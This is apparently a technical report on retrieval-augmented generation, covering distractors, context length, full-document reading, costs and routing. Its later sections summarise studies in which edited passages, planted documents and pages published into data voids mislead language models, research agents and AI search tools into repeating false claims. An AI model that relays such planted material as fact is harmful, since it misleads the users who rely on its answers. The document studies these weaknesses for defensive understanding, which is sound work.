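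The effect almost disappeared with excerpts of 80 words. Qwen2.5 scored 31.0% with the answer excerpt alone and 29.5% with 19 strong distractors, and weak distractors did not improve exact match. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts preserve more of the context that identifies the right passage. The size of the effect depends strongly on how the text is cut, and the tests covered only one dataset and two models of under 3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in commercial systems.

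Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, ran a similar comparison on larger models, with whole documents instead of excerpts. They took 270 questions about long PDFs and added either two or four documents to the one with the answer. Some additions were on the same subject but did not contain the answer. Others came from the same pool and had a similar length, but the researchers drew them at random. A language model judged the responses, and the table gives the percentage correct:

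| Added documents | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| 2 on the same subject | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| 2 at random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 on the same subject | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| 4 at random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

For gpt-5-mini, documents on the same subject lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random ones, a statistically significant difference when the researchers pooled both sizes. Grok's results point the same way only with four documents, and Gemini's show no consistent pattern. The documents on the same subject were also slightly longer, which may explain part of the difference. Competition therefore still affects 2026 models, but it lowers their accuracy far less than it lowered Phi-2's.

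A shared format may also make a distractor strong. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 inputs of 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens, and asked for a value from one of them. Both models scored 100% when the other records were about the same subject but gave a different kind of information. When all the records had the same format but described different people or things, Claude scored 88.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 96.7%, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The results suggest that a company with thousands of contracts based on one template might have more trouble with distractors than one with varied documents on a single topic.

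### The effect of length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured the effect of length without competing passages. They put the necessary information at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant text between them. They also asked the models to copy out the information and the question word for word, to check that they could still find both. With 30,000 tokens of input, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

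The irrelevant text consisted of essays, which could have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced it with blank space. Accuracy still fell. In the strictest version, they blocked the model's attention to the filler, so the filler only increased the distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama lost 19.6 points on school maths problems and 21.1 on multiple-choice questions. A likely cause is that such long distances are rare in training.

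Larger models from the same period lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o dropped 7.0 points on the maths problems and 1.0 on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 dropped 3.9 points on the multiple-choice questions but gained 6.2 on the maths. The paper's figures for Claude are identical on two unrelated tasks, probably because of a copying error, so they are hard to use.

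When Chroma lengthened the surrounding text without changing the question or the sentence containing the answer, accuracy fell across the 18 models it tested. It fell faster when the question and the answer were worded less similarly. Adding one distractor, such as a sentence about the best writing tip from a college professor when the question asked about a college classmate, lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs are a problem, but it published its code, and its results fit those of Du and colleagues.

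In *MUDDLE*, a more recent test, adding four random documents to the original roughly tripled the median input, from 116,000 to 362,000 characters (about 90,000 tokens). Compared with the original document alone, gpt-5-mini answered about 4 fewer of the 270 questions correctly, Gemini about 6 fewer and Grok about 10 fewer. The effect of length itself may be even smaller, because random documents can also be mildly distracting. Ten passages of 800 tokens total only 8,000 tokens, so length is probably a minor concern for a RAG system with a model of this kind.

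Small models can partly avoid the problem by working in two steps. Du and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model first copy out the relevant text and then answer from that copy alone. When the original input included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised the model's accuracy on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points from the same method on questions with many documents. If the model fails to copy a relevant sentence in the first step, it cannot recover it in the second.

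### How many passages to retrieve

In the controlled experiments, the input always contained the answer. In practice, adding passages may supply an answer that was missing, but the benefit usually levels off. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary search results, going from 20 to 50 passages improved accuracy by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o-mini on a test of memory for AI agents. The score was 36.6% with one passage, 47.1% with five, 48.3% with fifteen and 48.1% with thirty. The differences among the last three scores are small enough to be due to chance.

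The best number of passages varies. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which uses collections of texts by a single author, answers kept improving as the number of passages rose from five to fifteen, even though a growing share of the passages was useless. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy peaked at three passages for questions about materials and at five for questions about adjuvants, and then declined.

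The quality of the retriever may explain some of this variation. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Killingback, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers on Natural Questions with very small answering models. Accuracy was still rising at five passages with BM25, the weakest retriever. It peaked at about three passages with ColBERT, a stronger retriever based on embeddings, and at one or two with the researchers' own retriever, the strongest.

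Their explanation is that a strong retriever usually ranks the answer first, so further passages add mostly noise, whereas a weak one often needs several attempts. The following example uses invented numbers. Let *r*(*k*) be the share of questions for which the top *k* passages include the answer, and suppose that each additional passage makes the model lose 3% of the answers it would otherwise get right. Ignoring what the model knows from training, accuracy is then

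$$A(k)=r(k)\times 0.97^{\,k-1}$$

| Passages | Strong retriever, answer included (%) | Accuracy (%) | Weak retriever, answer included (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80.0 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 85 | 82.5 | 42 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 87 | 81.9 | 50 | 47.0 |
| 5 | 89 | 78.8 | 61 | 54.0 |

Another passage improves accuracy only if it increases *r* by more than about 3% of its current value. The third passage raises *r* from 85 to 87 (2.4%) for the strong retriever, so accuracy falls, and from 42 to 50 (19%) for the weak one, so accuracy rises.

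The constant loss of 3% is a simplification. Better answering models lose less per added passage, which raises the best number of passages for any retriever. A strong retriever may also find stronger distractors, which would lower that number. Killingback and colleagues offer their explanation as a theory and did not test it separately. They trained their answering model on one to three passages at a time, so some of the decline beyond three may occur because the model was not used to inputs with that many passages.

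In the Estby example, the harbour authority's report was already among the first ten passages, so *r* cannot rise further. Twelve passages would give the model three sources for 1987 and seven for 1978. All forty would give it only a few for 1987 and more than thirty for 1978, because nearly every passage further down the list copies the error.

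## Reading the whole collection instead of a selection

A designer could avoid a retriever's mistakes by giving the answering model whole documents and letting it find the relevant sentences itself. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found that strong models now do this well, and that systems lose more correct answers through ordinary search than through reading. But their models read a few hundred thousand tokens at most, and in the main comparison the researchers had already picked out the relevant documents.

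### A test that asks for line numbers

Banerjee and colleagues number every line of the input and ask for a short answer plus the numbers of all the lines it is based on. In one test, line 1,284 of a long text made from books mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The model gets one point for naming Stuart, one for citing line 1,284, and a joint point only if it does both, so guessing the name isn't enough. The joint score doesn't capture the whole chain of reasoning, because the model also has to know that brandade contains fish.

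The inputs ranged from 10,000 to 1 million characters (about 240,000 tokens). The researchers tested ten commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three models with downloadable weights, but they did not run every model on every test.

The easiest test required models to combine two short facts hidden among thousands of unrelated ones. For example, one line might state that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand and another that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai, and the question was which wearable came from a company in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length. The brandade questions were harder. At 1 million characters, Gemini 3 Flash got 15 of 16 right and GPT-5 got 14, while the older GPT-4.1 got 11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 5. Sixteen questions is a small sample, but the large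 difference between two successive Gemini models suggests that results from 2024 or 2025 are a poor guide to how well current models read.

### Finding one passage and finding all of them

Answering many questions requires facts from several documents. *MultiHop-RAG*, a public test that Banerjee and colleagues adapted, has 609 news articles and questions that each require two to four facts from different articles. The researchers cut the articles into passages of 256 tokens and ran an embedding search for 2,255 questions. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

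Simple probability explains much of the difference. If a question needs *m* passages and the search finds each with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all})=p^{m},\qquad P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^{m}$$

If the search finds each of three passages with probability *p* = 0.8, it finds at least one 99% of the time but all three only 51% of the time. To find all three for 90% of questions, *p* would have to be about 0.965.

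Real searches do somewhat better than the formula predicts. On a sample of 50 questions, the top ten passages contained 49.6% of the individual facts. If the search found each fact independently, it would find complete evidence for about 25% of questions that need two facts, 12% of those that need three and 6% of those that need four. It actually found complete evidence for 28% of all the questions, probably because some questions are easy to search for and the search tends to find all their facts together.

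A search also compares each passage with the question alone, but a passage may look relevant only to someone who has already read another one. A search for "brandade" can find a sentence about salted cod, but the sentence about Stuart's diet shares no content words with the question. In a text of 1 million characters, split into 5,671 lines, the embedding search had to return 920 lines to include all the evidence for every two-step question, and 104 lines for every one-step question. The hardest question sets each figure, so most questions needed fewer lines. A reranker cut the numbers to 149 for two-step questions and 1 for one-step questions, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the basic search.

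### Whole articles against retrieved passages

Banerjee and colleagues then gave three models the same 50 news questions, either with retrieved passages or with whole articles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models also had to cite lines:

| Input | Questions with all facts in the input (%) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 passages | 28 | 60 | 48 | 44 |
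| Top 50 passages | 58 | 72 | 70 | 64 |
| Top 200 passages | 90 | 76 | 74 | 66 |
| Whole articles | 100 | 86 | 82 | 78 |

GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly with ten passages, although the passages contained complete evidence for only 28%. Some of its correct answers must have come from guessing, training data or partial evidence. All three models did much better with whole articles than with ten passages.

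With 50 questions, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The gaps of 26 to 34 points at ten passages are too large to be chance, but the gaps at 200 passages could be chance. When the researchers asked for an answer without line numbers, GPT-5 scored 82% with whole articles and 78% with 200 passages, a difference of two questions, and Claude scored 68% with both. But a larger run of 200 questions supports the main result. In that run, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 88.5% with whole articles, 74.0% with 200 passages and 52.5% with ten.

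A more serious limit is that the two methods started from different material. The whole-article input averaged 58,000 tokens and always contained every article with a needed fact, plus 20 others drawn at random. The search had to find its passages among all 609 articles, which total 1.2 million tokens. In effect, a perfect search had narrowed the collection to about two dozen articles before the model started reading. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the gap as the combined loss from finding the documents, finding the passages and reading them. The comparison measures how much an imperfect search lowers performance, but it doesn't show how a model would do with all 609 articles.

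Their second comparison is fairer. Each question was about one of 11 research papers and identified it only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Both methods used the same 11 papers, but the search could give the model only three paragraphs. A judging model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On 150 questions that the papers answered, GLM-5.2 scored 0.74 with the full papers and 0.48 with the three paragraphs. On 50 questions that the papers did not answer, it scored 0.50 with the full papers and 0.68 with the paragraphs. Banerjee and colleagues regard the second result as an accident, because a model that receives useless paragraphs declines to answer, which is sometimes correct. But it is still a disadvantage for users if reading the full papers makes a model more willing to answer questions that the papers do not answer.

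Better indexing narrowed the gap between retrieval and reading the papers in full. A paragraph cut out of a paper often contains nothing that identifies the paper. When the researchers added the title to each paragraph before computing its embedding, the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results rose from 43.5% to 61.0% in a search over about 281 papers. GPT-5's score on answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 when it read the 11 papers in full. The study didn't test reranking or a mix of keyword and embedding search on either the news or the papers, so a well-built retrieval system would probably narrow the gap further.

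### Correct answers with incomplete evidence

The joint score is much lower than the answer score, even with whole articles. GPT-5 answered 86% of the news questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every needed line on only 28%. The figures were 78% and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 82% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person who checks the cited lines would often find only part of the evidence for a correct answer.

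The joint scores do not reliably show whether retrieval or full reading gives better citations. GPT-5's joint score was higher with only four retrieved passages (34%) than with whole articles, although those passages contained all the necessary facts for just 14% of the questions. This is possible because the scoring apparently did not require the model to cite facts that the search missed, which have no line numbers in the input.

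Some omissions may also be reasonable. In a variant of the brandade test, the researchers added a line explaining that brandade is made with salted cod. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the vegan in 64.6% of cases and the line about a food or drink in 21.4%. It may well have known what brandade is and not needed the second line, though its instructions were to cite every line behind the answer. GPT-5 cited each line in at least 95% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in over 99%.

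In another variant, the added line contradicted common knowledge, for example by stating that black coffee is made by brewing beans in whole milk or that falafel contains minced lamb. The models were told to answer only from the text, so when asked who cannot drink black coffee, they were expected to name the lactose-intolerant character. Averaged over the models, correct answers fell from 76.2% to 69.2% and the joint score from 49.9% to 44.0%. According to the paper's abstract, the gap between the two scores widens under contradiction, but these averages show it narrowing slightly, from 26.3 to 25.2 points. The test also penalizes models that answer from accurate common knowledge instead of the text.

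### Searching inside a million tokens

The random articles and unrelated facts in these tests are fairly easy to ignore. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used distractors that are much harder to ignore. They gave each document a four-digit code, put all the documents into the input, and asked the model for the code of the one that best answered a question. The largest collection had 10,000 short web passages, or about 950,000 tokens. It contained the correct passages for 400 questions, plus 24 near-misses per question that a strong embedding model had picked. The smaller collections kept the 400 correct passages and a random share of the near-misses.

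The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash named the correct passage, and how often a small embedding retriever ranked it first:

| Passages in the collection | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Embedding retriever (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 16.2 | 20.2 |

Gemini's accuracy fell sharply, but so did the retriever's, and input length doesn't affect a retriever that embeds each passage separately. Most of the decline is therefore probably due to the growing number of near-misses. Some of these may answer the question and count as wrong only under the test's rules. On HotpotQA, the same kind of retriever still got 79.5% right with 10,000 documents. Reading everything brought no advantage here over an embedding search with a 0.6-billion-parameter network, but the results don't establish that a million tokens is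 too much for a model to read.

Gollapudi and colleagues trained a small model, BlockSearch, for the same task to see what goes wrong inside a model. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 passages to 0.2% with 10,000. Over the same increase, the correct passage's contribution to what attention passed on in one important layer fell from 91% to 1%. This is the competition for shares of attention that Ghaffari and colleagues describe. Making the collection 20 times as large would by itself reduce the correct passage's odds relative to the rest by a factor of 20. The odds fell by a factor of about 2,800 because the passage's score also dropped relative to the others.

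The most effective single fix on these web passages was to have the model pick 256 passages halfway through its computation and ignore the rest. This raised accuracy with 10,000 passages from 0.2% to 18.8%, close to the embedding retriever's. The model then selects by relevance, as a retriever does, but it can compare the question with every word of a passage, as a reranker can. On a test with questions such as which of 10,000 people likes Joshua trees, BlockSearch with this selection step and a second adjustment scored 13.5%, compared with 2.9% for the embedding retriever.

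### Computation, memory and price

In the standard design, a language model compares each token with itself and all the tokens before it, so *n* tokens require *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons. Fifty web pages of 4,000 tokens total 200,000 tokens, which is 25 times as long as ten passages of 800 tokens and requires about 625 times as many comparisons. Total computation rises by less than that, because the work in other parts of the model is proportional to the length. Some designs also skip many of the comparisons. BlockSearch, for instance, processes each document separately and compares only the question's tokens with those of every document.

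The model also has to keep the results in memory. For every token, each layer stores a key, which later tokens use to decide how much attention to pay to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model behind BlockSearch, has 28 layers with 8 sets of keys and values, each a list of 128 numbers that take up 2 bytes apiece. One token therefore needs

$$2\times 28\times 8\times 128\times 2=114{,}688\ \text{bytes}$$

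or 112 KiB. That comes to about 21 GiB for 200,000 tokens and 101 GiB for the collection of 10,000 passages. An embedding index of the same collection takes about 20 MB.

A provider can cache the keys and values and reuse them for later questions about the same text, but only if the text comes before the question and stays the same. Caching saves the first pass over the documents, but the model still has to compare each new question with every stored token. With the documents already cached, BlockSearch took 0.37 seconds per question for 500 passages and 4.51 seconds for 10,000, on eight graphics processors.

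Prices reflect both effects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 if they come from the cache. OpenAI publishes corresponding rates for its GPT-6 models. The 50 pages then cost the following, in US dollars and without the charges for the answer or for putting text into the cache:

| Model | Per million input tokens | 200,000 new tokens | 200,000 cached tokens |
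|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Reading 50 pages is affordable for an important question, but $2 per question would be a lot for a service that answers millions a day, especially since ten passages cost only $0.08 with the same model. Caching reduces the cost from the second question on. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to put text into Astra's cache, so two questions about the same 50 pages cost $2.50 + $0.20 = $2.70 instead of $4.00. But caches expire. For its earlier Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Caching is therefore more useful to a lawyer with many questions about one contract than for web search, which usually brings up different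 pages for each question.

A model can read a whole collection at once only if it fits in the context window. According to OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. That is about 230 pages of 4,000 tokens each. The 609 news articles in Banerjee and colleagues' test would not fit. OpenAI also doubles Astra's input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, so a full input costs about $18.44 per question.

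No source here gives the size of a commercial web index, so this estimate assumes 1 billion pages of 4,000 tokens, or 4 trillion tokens. That would fill Astra's input more than 4 million times. Luna, the cheapest model in the table, could read the pages in shorter pieces, but this would cost $400,000 for a single question, and still $400 if prices fell a thousandfold. Storing the keys and values in advance would take about 459 petabytes, even for a model as small as Qwen3-0.6B, while an index with one vector per page would need about 2 terabytes. Some kind of search therefore has to come first, but it is now affordable to have a model read more of the results. For example, Astra could read all forty Estby passages that bear on the date, 32,000 tokens in total, for $0.32.

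### Systems that choose between the two

Since reading the full text takes more compute and does not always help, some systems choose between retrieval and full reading for each question. Self-Route tries retrieval first and gives the model the full document only if the model replies that the passages do not answer the question. This depends on the model reporting when it lacks information, and Joren and colleagues found that models often fail to do so. A model that has found two of three needed facts may give a partial answer, in which case the system never gives it the full document.

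*Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Pre-Route, that chooses between retrieval and full reading in advance. A language model looks at the question and at the document's title, type, length and opening lines, then makes the choice by estimating whether the answer is likely to be in one place or scattered.

They tested both methods on questions about single long documents and graded the answers from 0 to 4. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, as the answering model, the results were:

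| Method | Average grade | Questions sent to full reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieval | 3.32 | 0 |
| Always full reading | 3.46 | 100 |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41.1 |
| Pre-Route | 3.47 | 29.1 |

Pre-Route matched full reading while using it for fewer than a third of the questions. At Chen and colleagues' prices, reading a 100,000-token document in full costs 2.8 cents. If every document were that long, the average cost per question would be about 1.0 cent with Pre-Route and 1.2 cents with Self-Route. On a second set of questions, all multiple-choice, retrieval got 46% right, full reading 47% and Pre-Route 49%, so there was little to gain from choosing well between retrieval and full reading.

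The best choice also depends on the answering model. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, earned an average grade of 2.70 with retrieval and 2.13 with full reading. Even for the large model, retrieval was at least as good as full reading on 66% of the questions in the first set. Pre-Route picked the right option on 72%, modestly better than always choosing retrieval, because it is hard to predict from a document's title and opening lines whether a search will find the right passage in it.

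## False statements in retrieved sources

A model can receive a relevant passage, read it correctly and still give a false answer because the passage is wrong. With unaltered documents, much of the harm from retrieval came from searches that missed the answer or passages that distracted the model. The tourist website's page on the Estby lighthouse, by contrast, is on the right subject and answers the question directly, so a better retriever or a larger context window would not keep the model from using it.

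### One edited sentence

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often a false passage makes a model abandon an answer it had right. They first asked each model the questions without documents. Then they took a passage that contained the correct answer and changed one statement so that it supported a false answer of the same type, such as one city in place of another. Their measure, the misleading rate, covers only the questions that the model had answered correctly on its own:

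$$\text{MR}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat a_q\text{ matches }a_q^{-}\text{ and not }a_q^{*}\right]$$

*K* is the set of those questions, *â* is the model's answer after reading the edited passage, *a*⁻ is the false answer and *a*\* is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 if its condition is met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without documents. With edited passages, it keeps 60 of those answers, switches to the false answer on 16 and gives some other wrong answer on 4. Its misleading rate is 16/80, or 20%. Ordinary accuracy would not distinguish those 16 from the 20 questions the model never got right.

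Each model answered under two instructions. Under the strict one, it had to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and answer even if they seemed mistaken. Under the soft one, it could use the documents but was to prefer its own knowledge if they contradicted well-known facts. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. Given an edited passage that supported "Uncharted", it kept its answer under the soft instruction and switched under the strict one.

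The researchers tested fifteen systems. Seven are larger models that run on a provider's servers: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K3 and HY4-Preview. Four are small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B). The other four, Search-R1, ZeroSearch, REDSearcher and Search-P1, are search agents whose developers trained them by rewarding successful searches, although here they received fixed passages like the rest. The table gives the misleading rates of five systems, in per cent, on general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and on questions from the US medical licensing exam:

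| System | TriviaQA, strict | TriviaQA, soft | Medical exam, strict | Medical exam, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 18.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| HY4-Preview | 29.8 | 13.1 | 27.8 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 24.3 |
| Search-R1 | 49.6 | 41.3 | 52.6 | 43.8 |

Averaged over all fifteen systems, the strict instruction raised the rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points on the three general question sets. The increase is unsurprising, since the models did what the instruction asked, but the rates are high for questions the models had just answered correctly. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 gave up about one in five of its correct answers under the strict instruction and about one in twelve even under the soft one. The edited statement misled models more often at the end of the passage (37.0% on TriviaQA with the strict instruction) than at the beginning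 (31.4%) or in the middle (30.3%).

Annotators checked 1,000 edited passages and approved 88.1% of them. The average difference between the instructions was slightly larger on the approved passages, so flawed edits do not explain it. Comparisons between systems are less certain because each system has its own set *K*, and a weak model's set may consist mainly of easy questions.

The strict instruction had no clear advantage when the passages were correct. On TriviaQA, it changed accuracy by half a point or less on average in each of the three groups of systems. But most of these questions are about settled facts. A company whose prices or rules have changed since the model was trained needs the model to answer from the documents rather than from its memory, and few of these questions test that case.

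Zhou and colleagues looked for a benefit more directly in a separate audit of 500 TriviaQA questions, with compressed versions of two small models. They counted how often an edited passage replaced a right answer with the false one, and how often an unedited passage corrected a wrong answer. The results in per cent:

| Model | Instruction | Right answers replaced | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
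| Llama-3-8B | Soft | 50.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Strict | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Soft | 54.2 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Strict | 63.8 | 73.0 |

The strict instruction increased the harm by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen, both too large to be chance. Corrections changed by −2.1 and +0.1 points, which could easily be chance, so the audit gives no evidence that the strict instruction improves them, though a small gain is possible. The other passages in these inputs came from unrelated questions, so only the model's own memory contradicted the false statement.

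### Several true sources against one false one

Deep research agents, which search and read over many steps before they write a report, could in principle do better because they can look for other sources. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions about invented business records. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Combining certificate lists with delivery records gives the answer, Brindle Components. A second set of records, from the accounts department and the entrance gate, leads to the same answer, but no single record states it. The researchers then added one short trade article that named a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, and left everything else unchanged.

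The table shows accuracy for the four models that did well without the false article, and the share of their right answers that changed to the false one, all in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with it | Right answers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

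Two agreeing sets of records did not protect the agents from the false article, mainly because the agents rarely collected a complete set. In a run the researchers examined in detail, GPT-5.4 found both the false article and at least one true record for every question. But it made only 4.5 searches per question, compared with 7.1 when there was no false article. It switched to the false answer on 68 questions, and had collected a complete set of records for only 10 of them.

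When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, along with the false article, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. It had managed only 12 in the examined run, when it had to search. Agreement among sources can therefore protect a model that has read them all. The paper describes early stopping with a simple formula. Suppose an agent needs *m* more steps to disprove the article, stops with probability *s* before each step, and gives the false answer whenever it stops too soon. The probability of a false answer is then

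$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 5, it is 67%. More searches would not change this, because the agent has already stopped.

The test is deliberately hard, since the false answer is in plain words and the true one has to be pieced together. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. Many true facts on the web are also easy to find in plain words, so the drops of 66 to 88 points probably overstate the risk for ordinary questions.

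### False conclusions in research reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 100 open-ended tasks. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the material the agents could search, without publishing anything online. They counted an agent as misled on a task only if its report endorsed the false conclusion, not if the report merely mentioned or rejected it.

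The researchers ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. Without the added documents, no report contained the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed it. Yet the researchers had kept only documents that these three models and two others all classified as misleading when asked to check them with a search. So the models could recognise these documents as false, but they often failed to do so during a longer task.

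The rate depended heavily on when the false material arrived. It was 40.5% when the material arrived before the research began, 44.2% during the search and 85.5% just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that receives the material early can still find something that contradicts it. The material's position in the search results hardly mattered, with rates between 64.5% and 66.2%.

These figures don't measure how often research reports are wrong in practice. The researchers put the documents where the agents could find them, whereas a false page on the open web may never come up in a search. Some of the false conclusions also concerned invented methods or events, and there may be no page refuting these because nobody had heard of them.

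### Subjects with no other sources

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested that last situation with ten commercial AI search tools. In April 2026, they published articles about an invented concept, an invented product and one side of a much-discussed question of opinion, then queried the tools for a week. Eight of the ten, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok, cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported the result for these four and noted that the other subjects mostly did not spread.

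| Subject | Tools that cited an article | Later answers with a citation (%) | Later answers with a distinctive detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 4.7 |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8 | 3.5 |

The percentages cover only answers from the day a tool first cited an article on that subject. Over the whole week and all subjects, the tools cited the articles in 17.5% of 1,004 answers and repeated one of their distinctive details in 7.5%. DeepSeek never cited them. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing web pages on the opinion question crowded out the new ones. Something similar may explain the result for the product. It was invented too, but questions about what to buy also bring up pages about real products.

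A tool can cite an article without treating its claims as true. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37.1% of its later answers but never repeated a distinctive detail from them. The study did not measure whether the answers were factually correct, so an answer that cited an article but warned that the concept had only one source would still count as a citation.

Such warnings seem to be uncommon. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues published one web page on each of 56 subjects about which the web had little reliable information. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these subjects. The relevant page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a citation. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited the page or used its content included a warning. Sceptically worded questions made the page slightly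 less likely to appear and a warning slightly more likely, but the researchers found no evidence of a large effect.

### Independent sources and copies

A false claim can spread from one source to others. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment in which Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues posted research papers about an invented disease that thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By mid-April 2024, according to ThePrint, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity were presenting the disease as real. NDTV reports that researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the papers in an article in *Cureus*, a medical journal. A search might now return both the original papers and the journal article, which look like two independent sources but have the same origin.

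Probability theory gives a precise measure of what this costs. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent source that makes the claim multiplies the odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{source }i\text{ makes the claim}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{source }i\text{ makes the claim}\mid\text{false})}$$

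Suppose there are only two possible dates and a source gives the right one 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75/0.25 = 3. Ten such independent sources that agree multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If the odds were even at the start, the probability that the claim is true rises to 99.998%. But if nine of the ten copied the tenth without checking, they would have repeated its date whether or not it was right. Their ratios are therefore 1, so the ten sources multiply the odds by only 3, and the probability is 75%.

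In the Estby example, the model received seven passages from tourist sites that gave the date as 1978 and one from the harbour authority's report that gave it as 1987. If each tourist site is right 75% of the time and the harbour authority 95% of the time, the odds of being right are 3 to 1 for each site and 19 to 1 for the authority. If the seven sites were independent, together they would favour 1978 by 3⁷/19, or about 115 to 1. If they are copies of one page, they count as one source, and the odds favour 1987 by 19/3, or about 6 to 1.

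Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Two journalists may do their own reporting but rely on the same press release. For such cases, statisticians use an effective number of sources. If the errors of *n* sources are equally large on average and each pair has correlation *ρ*, averaging them is as informative as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table gives the effective number for three group sizes:

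| Sources | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1 |

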